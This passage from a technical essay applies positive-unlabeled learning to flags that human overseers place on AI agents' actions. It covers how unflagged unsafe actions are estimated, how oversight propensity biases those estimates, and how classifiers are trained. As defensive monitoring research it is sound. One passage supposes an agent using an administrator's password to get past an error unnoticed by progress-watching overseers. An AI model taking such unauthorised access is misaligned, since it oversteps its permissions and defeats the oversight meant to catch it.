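| Can only flag, e = 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 7.2% | not studied |

Few trainers used the strategy that most resembles flagging, which is to punish mistakes and give no feedback on other actions. In 128 of the 227 sessions, the trainer punished fewer than half of the incorrect actions. Loftin and colleagues recruited many of these volunteers from dog-training groups, which surely raised the number who mostly rewarded. In three later experiments with paid online workers, 86% of the 519 sessions combined rewards and punishments, and 11% relied mostly on rewards. Whether the agent appeared as a dog, robot, snake or arrow made no statistically significant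 difference.

The meaning of silence therefore depends partly on who is giving the feedback, and it can change during a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers changed strategy in 15% of sessions, most often from mostly rewarding to both rewarding and punishing. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these trainers began to punish the remaining mistakes once the dog was mostly getting it right. An agent that kept its earlier estimate of μ⁻ would then misinterpret silence.

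Mistaken feedback weakens the inference. Loftin and colleagues estimated that the volunteers' feedback was wrong about 8.5% of the time. One participant reported hitting the wrong buttons at first, and another had trouble with timing. At that error rate, silence from a trainer who mostly rewards raises a 10% risk to about 36%, instead of the 50% it would reach without errors.

Estimating the trainer's strategy helped the agents learn. One of the two algorithms in the second volunteer study assumed that trainers rewarded and punished equally readily, so it ignored silence. The other estimated the trainer's strategy during the session. It reached a fully correct policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the algorithm that ignored silence. It made its estimate by checking how often the trainer had stayed silent after right and wrong moves in situations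 where earlier feedback had already identified the right move. An agent whose overseer can only flag has no confirmed safe actions, so it can't estimate the strategy this way.

### When reacting takes effort

Reacting to an unsafe action costs an overseer time and attention, particularly if it means taking over the controls. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built this cost into a model of people who supervise robots. A person compares the action they would take themselves with what they expect the robot to do. The difference in value between the two is the expected gain from intervening. Writing k for the effort, the model gives

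P(intervene) = Φ(expected gain − k),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the gain just matches the effort. Suppose k is 3. If intervening would gain 3, the person does so half the time, but if it would gain only 1, the person does so about 2% of the time. With k at zero, the smaller gain would be enough for an intervention 84% of the time.

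Korkmaz and Bıyık conclude that where a person chose not to intervene, the robot's actions were "already good enough". In their model, though, this means only that the expected improvement wasn't worth the effort of intervening. If intervening is laborious, a good deal of harm can go unflagged. A developer can therefore make overseers more likely to flag minor harms by making flags easier to give, for example with one button instead of a form.

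The conclusion also depends on what the person expected. In the model, people decide before they see the robot's next action, so their silence reflects the action they predicted. If they trust the robot too much, they predict a safe action and stay silent while it takes an unsafe one. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people predict the robot accurately. In their study, ten participants watched a robot arm try three times to fit a block through a hole in a box, then supervised it. They intervened 30% to 40% of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a neural network did, and better than a baseline that always predicted no intervention. People who intervene that often are watching closely, so their silence is much more informative than a user's approval of the fiftieth prompt.

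### Reacting late

Korkmaz and Bıyık also note that their model is based only on the present moment, whereas people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. More recent data suggest that this matters a lot. For *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, with 24 training runs and about 200,000 time steps in total. They had separately trained a robot to do each task well, which let them score how good every action was and how close the arm was to success at each step.

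People tended to take over after the arm had stalled or slipped back for a while. The arm's actions were about equally good where people intervened and where they didn't, which suggests that people weren't reacting to bad actions. On held-out test data, a model based on recent progress identified 61% of the interventions, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. People intervened at only 17.5% of the moments predicted by the progress model and 11.4% of those predicted by the other model.

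The study was small, and its procedure may have shaped the result. Its description says participants intervened when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making too little progress, so they may have been following instructions. The tasks also involved no danger, and people might react faster to a robot arm swinging toward someone's face. The study also does not refute everything in MILE, because the model that performed worse was a simpler rule from another method, with no term for effort. The data mainly count against the idea that people judge each action on its own.

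If people do respond to stalled progress, the most worrying unsafe actions for a safety record are those that speed up the work. For example, an agent might use an administrator's password to get around an error and keep working. An overseer who steps in only when the agent seems stuck would not flag this, but might well flag a cautious agent that stopped at the error.

Late reactions also put flags on the wrong actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. In the rest, the robot's action at that moment was at least as good by the same measure, so treating every correction as a flag on the action it interrupted would produce many wrong flags. Suppose one flag in ten in the 10,000-action example landed on the next action instead of the unsafe one, and nine in ten of those next actions were safe. About 27 safe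 actions would then be flagged, so a flag would no longer be reliable proof of danger. If the overseer marked a stretch of behavior instead of a single action, the stretch would at least contain the cause.

### Treating flags as a rulebook

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found that people who learn prohibitions infer that anything the rules don't mention is permitted, while people who learn permissions infer that it is prohibited.

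In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated one of these experiments with 80 adults, who read about mice on a farm with four barns. Half of them learned that mice must not visit the red or yellow barn. They rated a visit to the green barn 5.74 on average, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The other half learned that mice were allowed to visit the red and yellow barns, and rated a visit to the green barn 1.93 on average.

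Flags look like prohibitions, so a person reading a list of them would probably conclude that anything not listed is allowed. This was reasonable in the experiment because the story said the rulebook had only two rules. Nichols and Gaus based their predictions on the idea that learners expect a teacher to choose examples that teach as much as possible. If someone who knows all the rules mentions only two barns, the listener can infer that the others are probably allowed. An overseer's failure to flag the green barn doesn't support that inference if the overseer never looked at it.

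The same habit could affect the overseers. An overseer who thinks of flagging as teaching may flag one case of password-writing, assume that the agent has understood, and ignore the next twenty, while one who thinks of it as record-keeping would flag all twenty-one. Their logs of the same behavior would differ greatly, so it is worth telling overseers whether they are supposed to teach or keep records.

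Nichols and Gaus also found that people are less inclined to treat an unmentioned action as permitted if it could do harm. An agent could reasonably copy this caution, but it would need some idea of which unflagged actions might be harmful, and it can't learn that from the flags alone.

### Matching the assumption to the oversight

SCAR is reasonable when a developer has designed the oversight to satisfy it. If a lottery selects 30% of all actions and careful reviewers catch every unsafe one among them, the propensity is 0.3 for every kind of unsafe action. Both the lottery and the careful review are needed. If the reviewers catch all the file deletions they inspect but only a tenth of the actions that write passwords, the propensities are 0.3 and 0.03, even if the lottery is fair.

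The probabilistic gap assumption suits reviewers who see the same information as the agent and flag an action only when they are fairly sure. Their doubts come from the same ambiguous features that make r(x) moderate, so ranking actions by how often reviewers flag them should work reasonably well. The assumption is a bad one for dangers that people overlook, such as a password in a long log file, and for harms that users report only after noticing the damage.

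For approval prompts and automatic classifiers, SAR is the safer choice. With prompts, the features should include session length, the type of request and any rule that approves the command in advance. A classifier's propensity is easier to estimate because a developer can run it on as many known unsafe actions as needed. Fatigue doesn't affect it either, and Anthropic found that its classifier's block rate stayed level regardless of session length. But the estimate applies only to dangers like those tested.

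When a person watches an agent live and can take over, SAR is plausible only if x includes the agent's recent history as well as its current action. If the log omits something that affects the overseer's attention, such as which reviewer was on duty, e(x) is an average over the omitted factor. That average may be accurate when the developer measures it but wrong a month later, if a different reviewer has taken over.

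## Estimating how many unsafe actions went unflagged

A single log determines the product αc, the share of all actions that are flagged, but not α or c separately. In the 10,000-action example, αc is 0.03. The log would contain about 300 flags if the agent acted unsafely 3% of the time and the overseer caught every unsafe action, if the agent acted unsafely 10% of the time and the overseer caught 30% of those actions, or if every action was unsafe and the overseer caught 3%. Knowing either α or c is enough to calculate the other, since α = 0.03/c, and the number of unflagged unsafe actions is then 300/c − 300. Many PU classifiers also need α as an input.

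### Why more features do not settle it

Recording more about each action doesn't remove the ambiguity. Let F be the distribution of features among all actions, H the distribution among unsafe ones and G the distribution among safe ones, so that

F = (1 − α)G + αH.

Suppose SCAR holds, so the flagged actions show what H looks like. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) gives the algebra for why α is still unknown. For any δ between 0 and α, the same F can be written as

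F = (1 − α + δ)G′ + (α − δ)H,

where G′ is a blend of G and H in the proportions 1 − α to δ. In the example, setting δ to 0.04 moves a random 400 of the 1,000 unsafe actions into the "safe" group. The log then appears to hold 600 unsafe actions and 9,400 safe ones, and not a single entry has changed. Nobody has confirmed what safe actions look like, so the data can't show that G′ is the wrong description of them.

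The data do put an upper limit on α. Unsafe actions of any kind can't outnumber all actions of that kind, so αH can't exceed F anywhere, and the limit is the smallest value of F/H. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, point out that nearly all estimators calculate this limit and report it as α. These estimators therefore rely on an assumption that makes the true α equal to the limit.

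### From separable classes to irreducibility

Bekker and Davis rank the usual assumptions from strongest to weakest. All of them concern the actions, and an estimator normally needs SCAR as well.

The strongest assumption is that the classes are separable, meaning that no safe action has the same features as an unsafe one. The 10,000-action example satisfies this because each kind of action is either always safe or always unsafe. Under SCAR, a developer could then count the unflagged actions that look like flagged ones.

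An anchor set is a group of actions that are all unsafe, and one such group is enough to estimate c. Suppose deleting a production database is always unsafe. Every unflagged deletion is then a miss, so the flagged share of these deletions equals c. In the strict version, a few feature values must define the group, such as a command and a folder. Bekker and Davis also describe a looser version, where any function of the features can define it, such as a score that combines dozens of them.

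Irreducibility, the weakest assumption, is that the distribution of safe actions doesn't contain a scaled-down copy of the distribution of unsafe ones. It can hold even if no group of actions is purely unsafe. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives an example with two bell curves. Suppose each action has a suspicion score, and the scores of safe and unsafe actions follow bell curves of equal width, with the unsafe curve centered higher. A safe action can have any score, but irreducibility still holds because the risk that an action is unsafe approaches 100% as its score rises.

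The assumption fails if even the riskiest actions are sometimes safe. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a shop that predicts purchases from demographic data, where no customer is certain to buy. An agent's log could easily have the same problem. If users sometimes approve deletions by phone and the log doesn't record those approvals, the most dangerous-looking deletion may be unsafe only 80% of the time.

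### Four estimators

Elkan and Noto's estimator (2008) is the simplest. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works. The developer trains a classifier to tell flagged actions from unflagged ones, and calibrates it so that about 20% of the actions with a score of 0.2 carry a flag. The developer then averages the scores of the flagged actions to estimate c. If the classes are separable and SCAR holds, every unsafe action scores c, so the average equals c. In the 10,000-action example, 275 flagged actions score 0.55 and 25 score 0.05. The average is 0.51, which gives an α of 5.9%.

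TIcE (Tree Induction for c Estimation), a 2018 method by Bekker and Davis, looks for an anchor set. It splits the log by feature values, as a decision tree does, and searches for the branch with the largest flagged share. It then estimates c as that share minus an allowance for chance. In the example, with a long enough log, that branch is file deletion, so the estimates are 0.55 for c and 5.5% for α.

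The kernel mean embedding method in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) tests candidate values of α. For each one, it removes that share of flagged-looking actions from the whole record and checks whether the remainder could be a real set of actions. In the example, file deletions make up 5% of the record and 91.7% of the flags. An α of 5% would remove file deletions equal to 4.6% of the record and leave 0.4%. An α of 6% would remove 5.5%, which is more than the record contains, so the method stops at an α of about 5.5%.

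Real actions have too many features for this kind of calculation. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two actions are, to summarize each sample as a single average. They then measure how far the remainder is from the nearest summary that a real set of actions could produce. This distance stays near zero until the candidate passes the ceiling, and then rises. The estimate is the candidate at which the slope of this distance crosses a threshold. KM2, the version used in later comparisons, sets the threshold by a rule of thumb that the researchers found by experiment.

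Best bin estimation needs only a classifier's scores. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier to tell flagged actions from unlabeled ones, and score a fresh set of both.
2. For each threshold, find the share of unlabeled actions and the share of flagged actions that score above it.
3. Divide the unlabeled share by the flagged share.
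4. Choose the threshold where this ratio, plus a margin for sampling error, is smallest, and report the ratio there as α.

If the unlabeled set is the whole record, 5% of all actions and 91.7% of flagged actions lie above a threshold just below 0.55. Dividing the first share by the second gives 5.5% again. If the unlabeled set contains only the unflagged actions, the ratio is 2.5%. This is the estimated unsafe share of that set, and it implies the same total.

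The group above the threshold, called the top bin, should contain no safe actions. Garg and colleagues show that if it does, the estimate can exceed α by up to (1 − α) times the share of all safe actions that fall in the bin, divided by the share of all unsafe actions that do, plus sampling error. With α at 10%, a top bin that holds 40% of the unsafe actions and 2% of the safe ones would raise the estimate to 14.5%. A higher threshold usually makes the bin purer but leaves fewer actions in it, which increases the sampling error. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) still uses this method to estimate α.

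### Reported errors

Garg and colleagues compared the four on images, with half of the unlabeled examples positive. The table gives the absolute error in α, so 0.03 means an estimate of 0.47 or 0.53. The last column shows results for their combined method, (TED)ⁿ, which alternates between best bin estimation and retraining the classifier.

| Task | Elkan and Noto | KM2 | TIcE | Best bin | (TED)ⁿ |
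|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 and 5–9 | 0.080 | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Photographs, two groups of five classes | 0.192 | 0.168 | 0.251 | 0.091 | 0.026 |
| Photographs of dogs and cats | 0.226 | 0.331 | 0.286 | 0.176 | 0.078 |

Garg and colleagues gave Elkan and Noto's method and best bin estimation an advantage in this comparison by using the true labels to choose when to stop training the classifiers. A developer with real PU data wouldn't have those labels. (TED)ⁿ didn't have this advantage but still performed best.

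More data improves some estimators much more than others. When Ramaswamy and colleagues increased the number of examples from 400 to 3,200, KM2's average error across six data sets fell from 0.108 to 0.030, while the average error of Elkan and Noto's method fell only from 0.119 to 0.071. Unless the classes are separable, part of the error in Elkan and Noto's method is a bias that remains even with unlimited data.

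These figures are probably too optimistic for an agent under oversight. An error of 0.03 is minor when α is 0.5, but it is 30% of the true value when α is 0.10 and three times the true value when α is 0.01. The researchers also chose the labeled positives at random, so SCAR held by design. The benchmarks therefore don't show what happens when overseers flag some dangers more readily than others.

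### Which way the estimate errs

In the 10,000-action example, all four methods put α between 5.5% and 5.9%, when it is really 10%. The cause is the same in each case. For any group of actions, the ratio F/H, with the flagged actions standing in for H, equals the overall share of flags divided by the group's own flag probability. The smallest ratio therefore belongs to the group with the highest flag probability. Whether a method looks for an anchor set, a top bin or the largest share it can subtract, it in effect takes the highest observed flag probability as the flag rate. (Elkan and Noto's average is slightly different, but flagged actions come mostly from the groups with high flag probabilities.)

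Let x* be the kind of action with the highest flag probability. The estimated flag rate is

ĉ = g(x*) = e(x*) · r(x*).

The estimated unsafe rate is α̂ = αc/ĉ, and dividing by α gives

α̂/α = [1 / r(x*)] · [c / e(x*)].

The factor 1/r(x*) measures overlap. It can't be less than 1, and it inflates the estimate when the most-flagged kind of action is sometimes safe. The factor c/e(x*) is the average propensity divided by the propensity for that kind of action. It shrinks the estimate when the most-flagged danger is easier to notice than the average one.

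Under SCAR, e(x*) equals c, so only the overlap factor remains. The estimate of c can therefore only be too low, and the estimate of α can only be too high. If the riskiest action is unsafe 80% of the time, a true α of 10% is estimated as 12.5%. The developer errs on the side of caution by overestimating how many unsafe actions are hidden. Zhu and colleagues found the same bias when they tested four estimators in ten settings where irreducibility failed. The average estimate was too high in 37 of the 40 combinations.

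This guarantee applies to true flag probabilities. A log gives only estimates of them, and the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose c is 0.3 and the log contains 100 kinds of always-unsafe action, each of which occurs three times. There is a 94% chance that at least one kind is flagged all three times. A developer who used the highest flagged share as the estimate of c would then conclude that the overseer flags every unsafe action. TIcE and best bin estimation include margins for chance to prevent this error.

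When overseers flag obvious dangers more often, the estimate can be too low. In the example, the most-flagged action is file deletion, which is always unsafe, so the overlap factor is 1. File deletion has a propensity of 0.55 and the average is 0.30, so the estimate is 0.30/0.55, or 55%, of the true value. A developer would infer 545 unsafe actions instead of 1,000. Subtracting the 300 flagged ones would leave an estimated 245 unflagged unsafe actions instead of 700.

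All of the missing cases involve passwords. The method correctly estimates that there were 225 hidden file deletions. For password-writing, it divides 25 flags by 0.55 and estimates 45 unsafe cases, 20 of them hidden, when there were actually 500, with 475 hidden. This estimate is about one eleventh of the true number because the propensity for password-writing is one eleventh of that for file deletion. If the overseer never noticed passwords, the method would estimate that there were no unsafe password-writing actions.

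No one could detect the mistake from the log, because the expected numbers of flags would be exactly the same if SCAR held with c at 0.55 and writing a password were unsafe only one time in eleven.

The next table applies the formula to other flagging patterns. The last three rows use the three invented kinds of action from the comparison of SCAR, SAR and the probabilistic gap. These kinds have true risks of 90%, 50% and 10%, and the table assumes 1,000 actions of each.

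| Case | Overlap factor | Propensity factor | Estimated α ÷ true α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-action example | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Same, with 500 of the 9,000 safe actions being harmless file deletions | 2 | 0.55 | 1.09 |
| Three kinds, SCAR | 1.11 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Three kinds, probabilistic gap | 1.11 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Three kinds, SAR with the riskiest flagged least | 2 | 0.57 | 1.13 |

In the second row, the estimate is nearly right only because two large errors cancel. In the last row, the estimate is too high even though the overseer flags the most dangerous actions least often. The kind of action flagged most often in that row has a 50% risk, so overlap doubles the estimate.

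Under SAR, the estimate of α can therefore be too high or too low. Under the probabilistic gap, the direction of the error is more predictable if some kind of action is always unsafe. That kind then has both the highest risk and the highest propensity, so the estimate can't be too high, and it is too low whenever propensities differ. The same is true under any form of SAR if the classes are separable. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (Zavitsanos and Paliouras, 2026) warns that methods that count hidden positives by assuming SCAR become biased and unreliable under SAR or the probabilistic gap. The formula implies that, when the classes are separable, this bias leads to undercounting unsafe actions.

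### Correcting for overlap

Most recent work on estimating α tries to remove the error due to overlap. Some older matching methods give estimates above the ceiling, because they use the multiple of the flagged distribution that best fits the whole record, and that multiple can exceed the record in places. According to *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), penalizing fits that exceed the record removes the systematic overestimation. But such a penalty can only bring the estimate down to the ceiling, which is still too high if even the riskiest actions are sometimes safe.

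Zhu and colleagues go further by using outside knowledge about risk. If SCAR holds and an audit finds that 80% of some kind of action is unsafe, dividing the probability that such an action is flagged by 0.8 gives c. Their general method, subsampling, discards unlabeled actions at random, keeping each with a probability at least as high as its risk. It then runs any standard estimator on the remaining actions and multiplies the result by the share kept. The method needs only upper limits on the risks, not exact values. If the limits are too loose, it removes less of the bias, but it never adds to it in the long run. Subsampling reduced the average error in 38 of the 40 combinations. With TIcE on handwritten 1s and 7s, for example, the error fell from 0.090 to 0.048.

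One of their applications, on medical conditions that people underreport, estimates the share of people who report a condition, not the share who have it. It allows the chance of reporting to vary with a person's features, as under SAR. For an agent, the equivalent of the reported share is αc, which a developer can calculate directly from the log.

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) estimates α without needing nearly pure groups. Suppose command length is unrelated to time of day among safe actions, but unsafe commands tend to be long and to run at night. The two features are then correlated in the mixed log. The method subtracts flagged-looking actions until the correlation in the remainder disappears, and uses the share subtracted as its estimate of α.

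On four data sets, the method's average error was between 0.013 and 0.053, compared with 0.063 to 0.110 for Elkan and Noto's method and 0.027 to 0.152 for KM2. Hirose and colleagues had altered these data to make the features independent within each class and to break irreducibility, which favored their method. On unaltered medical and crop data, its errors were 0.018 to 0.050, but they used the true labels to find suitable pairs of features, which a developer without confirmed safe actions can't do. Their statistical test for independence is more practical because it needs no confirmed safe examples. In simulations with 2,000 examples in each of two samples, the test detected a correlation of 0.2 more than 99% of the time.

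These corrections still assume that the flagged actions are typical of all unsafe ones. If they aren't, removing the overlap error can make the estimate worse. In the second row of the last table, the uncorrected estimate of α is 10.9%, close to the true 10%. Suppose an audit then shows that half of the file deletions are harmless. Zhu and colleagues' correction would raise the estimate of c from 0.275 to 0.55 and lower the estimate of α to 5.5%. Although the audit was accurate, the new estimate would miss nearly half of the unsafe actions.

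### Moving to new data

Unsafe actions may also become more or less common when an agent starts a new project. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate α for a new unlabeled sample from older PU data. Their kernel method has an explicit solution and a computable error bound, and it matched or beat competing methods in their tests. It is meant for cases where the unsafe rate changes but unsafe actions look the same as before, not for projects with new kinds of danger.

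For in-context PU learning, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on artificial PU data sets. Given a new data set, it returns a probability for every unlabeled example without further training. On 20 test tasks, it ranked positives above negatives more reliably than (TED)ⁿ, with an average score of 0.882 against 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it doesn't provide an estimate of α, and its training data all satisfied SCAR.

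A developer could average the model's probabilities to get a rough estimate of α, but the model was also trained on a limited range of data. Its unlabeled training sets were 10% to 90% negative and at most twice as large as the labeled ones. The 10,000-action example falls outside both ranges, because its silent actions are 93% safe and outnumber the flagged ones by 32 to 1.

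## Training a classifier on flagged and unflagged actions

A classifier that treats every unflagged action as safe learns the probability that an action is flagged, g(x), instead of its true risk, r(x). If the overseer flags 30% of every kind of unsafe action, no action can score above 0.3, however dangerous it is. An agent that refuses only actions scoring above 0.5 would then refuse nothing. The 0.5 cut-off is a convention that keeps the calculations simple.

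### Correcting the scores

Under SCAR, g(x) = c · r(x), so dividing each score g(x) by the flag rate c gives the true risk r(x). Bekker and Davis note that a developer who needs only decisions can lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.5c without rescaling the scores. When c is 0.3, the new cut-off is 0.15.

Dividing the score by c works only if the scores are well calibrated. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* therefore recommends using c during training, which makes the result less sensitive to a few flagged actions with unexpectedly low scores. One way to do this, which Elkan and Noto proposed, is to enter each unflagged action in the training data twice, once as unsafe and once as safe, with weights that add up to one. The weight of the unsafe copy is the probability that the action is unsafe given that it was not flagged. For example, if c is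 0.3 and an action's score is 0.15, its risk is 50% before we know whether it was flagged and 41% once we know it was not. The unsafe copy then gets a weight of 0.41 and the safe copy 0.59. Each flagged action is entered once, as unsafe, with a weight of one.

Neither correction works in the 10,000-action example, where the SCAR assumption does not hold. Even with the true c, password-writing scores only 0.17, so the agent permits it.

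### Correcting the training objective

Training usually means searching for the classifier with the lowest average loss, where the loss is a penalty for wrong scores. Let ℓ₁(x) be the classifier's loss on an action if the action is unsafe, and ℓ₀(x) its loss if the action is safe. With the simplest choice, 0-1 loss, a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs nothing. As before, H is the distribution of unsafe actions, G that of safe actions and F that of all actions. Writing E for an average over one of these distributions, the average loss is

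R = α · E_H[ℓ₁] + (1 − α) · E_G[ℓ₀].

The last term requires confirmed safe actions, which the developer doesn't have. But F is a mixture of G and H, so the loss on safe actions equals the loss from treating all actions as safe, minus the part that comes from unsafe ones:

(1 − α) · E_G[ℓ₀] = E_F[ℓ₀] − α · E_H[ℓ₀].

Substituting this gives

R = α · E_H[ℓ₁] + E_F[ℓ₀] − α · E_H[ℓ₀].

Under SCAR, the flagged actions are a random sample from H and the whole log is a sample from F, so a developer who knows α can estimate every term. PU researchers call this formula the unbiased PU risk, because for any fixed classifier the estimates average out to the true value over many data sets. ("Risk" here means average loss and has nothing to do with the true risk r(x) of an action.)

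Unlabeled data can be surprisingly useful in this formula. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a result that compares PU learning with ordinary training on confirmed examples of both classes. If the classifier is fairly simple, PU learning has the tighter error guarantee when

α/√n₁ + 1/√n < (1 − α)/√n₀,

where n₁ is the number of flagged actions, n the number of unlabeled ones and n₀ the number of confirmed safe ones. With 300 flagged actions, a separate sample of 10,000 unlabeled actions and an α of 0.10, the ordinary classifier would need more than about 3,250 confirmed safe actions to get a better guarantee. This compares worst-case limits, not actual errors, and it assumes SCAR and a known α.

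In a single log, F must include the flagged actions as well as the silent ones. Wang and colleagues show that using only the silent actions biases the estimate. With 0-1 loss, α = 0.10 and c = 0.30, this bias lowers the effective cut-off from a true risk of 50% to about 45%, and with c = 0.90, to about 37%. The agent becomes too cautious, though not dangerously so. In the corrected version, each silent action counts once as safe, while each flagged action counts 1/c times as unsafe and 1 − 1/c times as safe. At c = 0.3, these weights are 3.33 and −2.33. The negative weight offsets the unsafe silent actions that are counted as safe.

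### Why the estimate can fall below zero

This estimate of the average loss can be negative, even though the true average loss can't be. Suppose a very flexible classifier memorizes the 300 flagged entries in the 10,000-action log, perhaps from incidental details such as timestamps, and refuses only those 300 actions. Since it permits no flagged action, its estimated number of false-safe errors is zero. The formula estimates false alarms by subtracting the estimated number of unsafe actions among those refused from the total number refused. It counts each flagged action as 1/0.3 unsafe actions, so the result is 300 − 300/0.3 = 300 − 1,000 = −700.

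The classifier actually makes 700 errors because it permits every unflagged unsafe action. But a classifier that refuses all 1,000 unsafe actions gets an estimate of 0, so training would select the one that memorized the flags. If the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall indefinitely as the scores become more extreme.

Kiryo and colleagues prevent this by not letting the estimated loss on safe actions go below zero:

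R = α · E_H[ℓ₁] + max{0, E_F[ℓ₀] − α · E_H[ℓ₀]}.

The memorizing classifier and the correct one now both get an estimate of 0, so the training procedure must also discourage memorization. It works through the data in small batches, and whenever the difference inside the braces becomes too negative for a batch, it adjusts the classifier to raise that difference. The new estimate is slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

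In their first experiment, Kiryo and colleagues trained a neural network to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled images. When they used the unbiased formula, the estimated loss on the training data fell below zero, and the network ended up worse on new images than one trained on 100 labeled even digits and 50 labeled odd ones. A network trained with the non-negative formula ended up better than both.

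On three of four larger tasks, each with 1,000 labeled positives, the non-negative method beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same positives and roughly 250 to 560 labeled negatives. It did about as well as that classifier on the fourth task, which used newsgroup posts. These experiments show that the correction prevents overfitting, but because they satisfied SCAR and used the correct α, they don't show how well it works with a selective overseer.

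When unsafe actions are rare (small α), the flagged actions contribute little to the total loss, so the unflagged ones dominate training. Zavitsanos and Paliouras combine the non-negative formula with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right and so puts more emphasis on positives that resemble negatives. They report state-of-the-art results on imbalanced data under both SCAR and SAR.

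### Using the wrong unsafe rate

All these formulas need a value for α, and estimates of α can be far off. Suppose the developer uses α′ instead of the true α, SCAR holds, and the loss is 0-1. Refusing the actions with features x adds F(x) − α′H(x) to the estimated loss, while permitting them adds α′H(x). The trained classifier therefore refuses them if

2α′ · H(x) > F(x).

By Bayes' theorem, H(x) = r(x) · F(x)/α. Substituting this and canceling F(x) gives

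r(x) > 0.5 · α/α′.

The wrong unsafe rate thus moves the cut-off. The table shows the effect when the true α is 0.10.

| Unsafe rate used, α′ | The agent refuses an action if its true risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% |
| 0.08 | 62.5% |
| 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.125 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 25% |

Halving α removes every warning, because it raises the threshold for refusal to 100% and no risk can exceed that. Doubling α makes the agent refuse any action with a risk above 25%, which may be annoying but is much less dangerous. Under SCAR, the usual estimates of α tend to be too high, which makes the agent more cautious. But they can be too low when overseers flag obvious dangers more readily than subtle ones, and the agent then permits too many actions.

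Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with values of α from 20% too low to 20% too high. On handwritten digits, underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other three tasks, a value 10% too high worked about as well as the true value or better, though a value 20% too high did worse than the true value on the newsgroup posts. They suggest that overestimates can help because a larger α moves the method further from the unbiased formula, which overfits badly. Overestimating α might not have this advantage with another training method, but it would still shift the cut-off.

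### Looking for safe actions first

Two-step methods do not use α. They first search the unflagged actions for some that are almost certainly safe, called reliable negatives, and then train an ordinary classifier to separate these from the flagged actions. Bekker and Davis explain that this assumes that safe and unsafe actions are separable and that actions with similar features usually have the same safety status. An action whose features differ greatly from those of every flagged action should then be safe.

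The spy technique uses flagged actions to decide how different is different enough:

1. Move a random part of the flagged actions into the silent set. These are the spies.
2. Train a simple classifier to separate the remaining flagged actions from this enlarged silent set.
3. Find the lowest score that any spy receives.
4. Treat silent actions that score below it as reliable negatives.

The spies are known to be unsafe, so their scores show how low a hidden unsafe action might score.

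In the 10,000-action example, the spy method can work even though SCAR is false. If the developer uses 30 of the 300 flagged actions as spies, there is a 94% chance that at least one is a password-writing action. If one is, its low score keeps the other password-writing actions out of the reliable negatives, leaving only the 9,000 safe actions. A classifier trained on these and the flagged actions will refuse both kinds of unsafe action.

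With only ten spies, however, there is a 41% chance that none involves a password. If none does, the 475 unflagged password-writing actions would become "reliable" negatives, and the final classifier would learn from these wrong examples. The same would usually happen with 30 spies if the developer ignored the lowest-scoring tenth as noise, because few of the spies involve passwords. Zavitsanos and Paliouras warn that two-step methods work poorly when labeled positives are scarce. For an agent, the developer needs enough flags for each important kind of danger, not just a large total.

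Bekker and Davis prefer two-step methods when the classes are far apart, because these methods then tolerate violations of SCAR better. They expect SCAR-based methods to work better when the classes are separable but close together, if SCAR holds.

Other two-step methods group similar actions instead of using scores. In *A proposal for PU classification under Non-SCAR using clustering and logistic model*, Furmańczyk and Paczutkowski (2026) mix some labeled positives into the unlabeled data and split this mixture into two clusters. They treat the cluster with more labeled positives as positive and the other as negative, train a classifier on these labels, and average the results of five repetitions.

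Across 11 real data sets and one artificial one, all with biased labels, average accuracy rose from 64% with the naive method to 71% with this one. But the F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.63 to between 0.54 and 0.56. The ability to rank positives above negatives also fell, from 0.77 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

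Accuracy is a poor measure for an agent, since permitting every action would be 90% accurate in the 10,000-action example. The other two measures matter more, and the naive method did better on both.

### Weighting each flag by its propensity

If the developer knows the flag propensity e(x), the unbiased formula needs only a small change. Bekker and colleagues observe that a flagged action with propensity e represents 1/e unsafe actions on average, of which 1/e − 1 were not flagged. Each flagged action should therefore get weight 1/e as an unsafe example and weight 1 − 1/e as a safe example. Each unflagged action gets weight 1 as a safe example.

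To see why this works, take one unsafe action. The overseer flags it with probability e and stays silent with probability 1 − e, so its average contribution to the estimated loss is

e · [ℓ₁/e + (1 − 1/e) · ℓ₀] + (1 − e) · ℓ₀ = ℓ₁.

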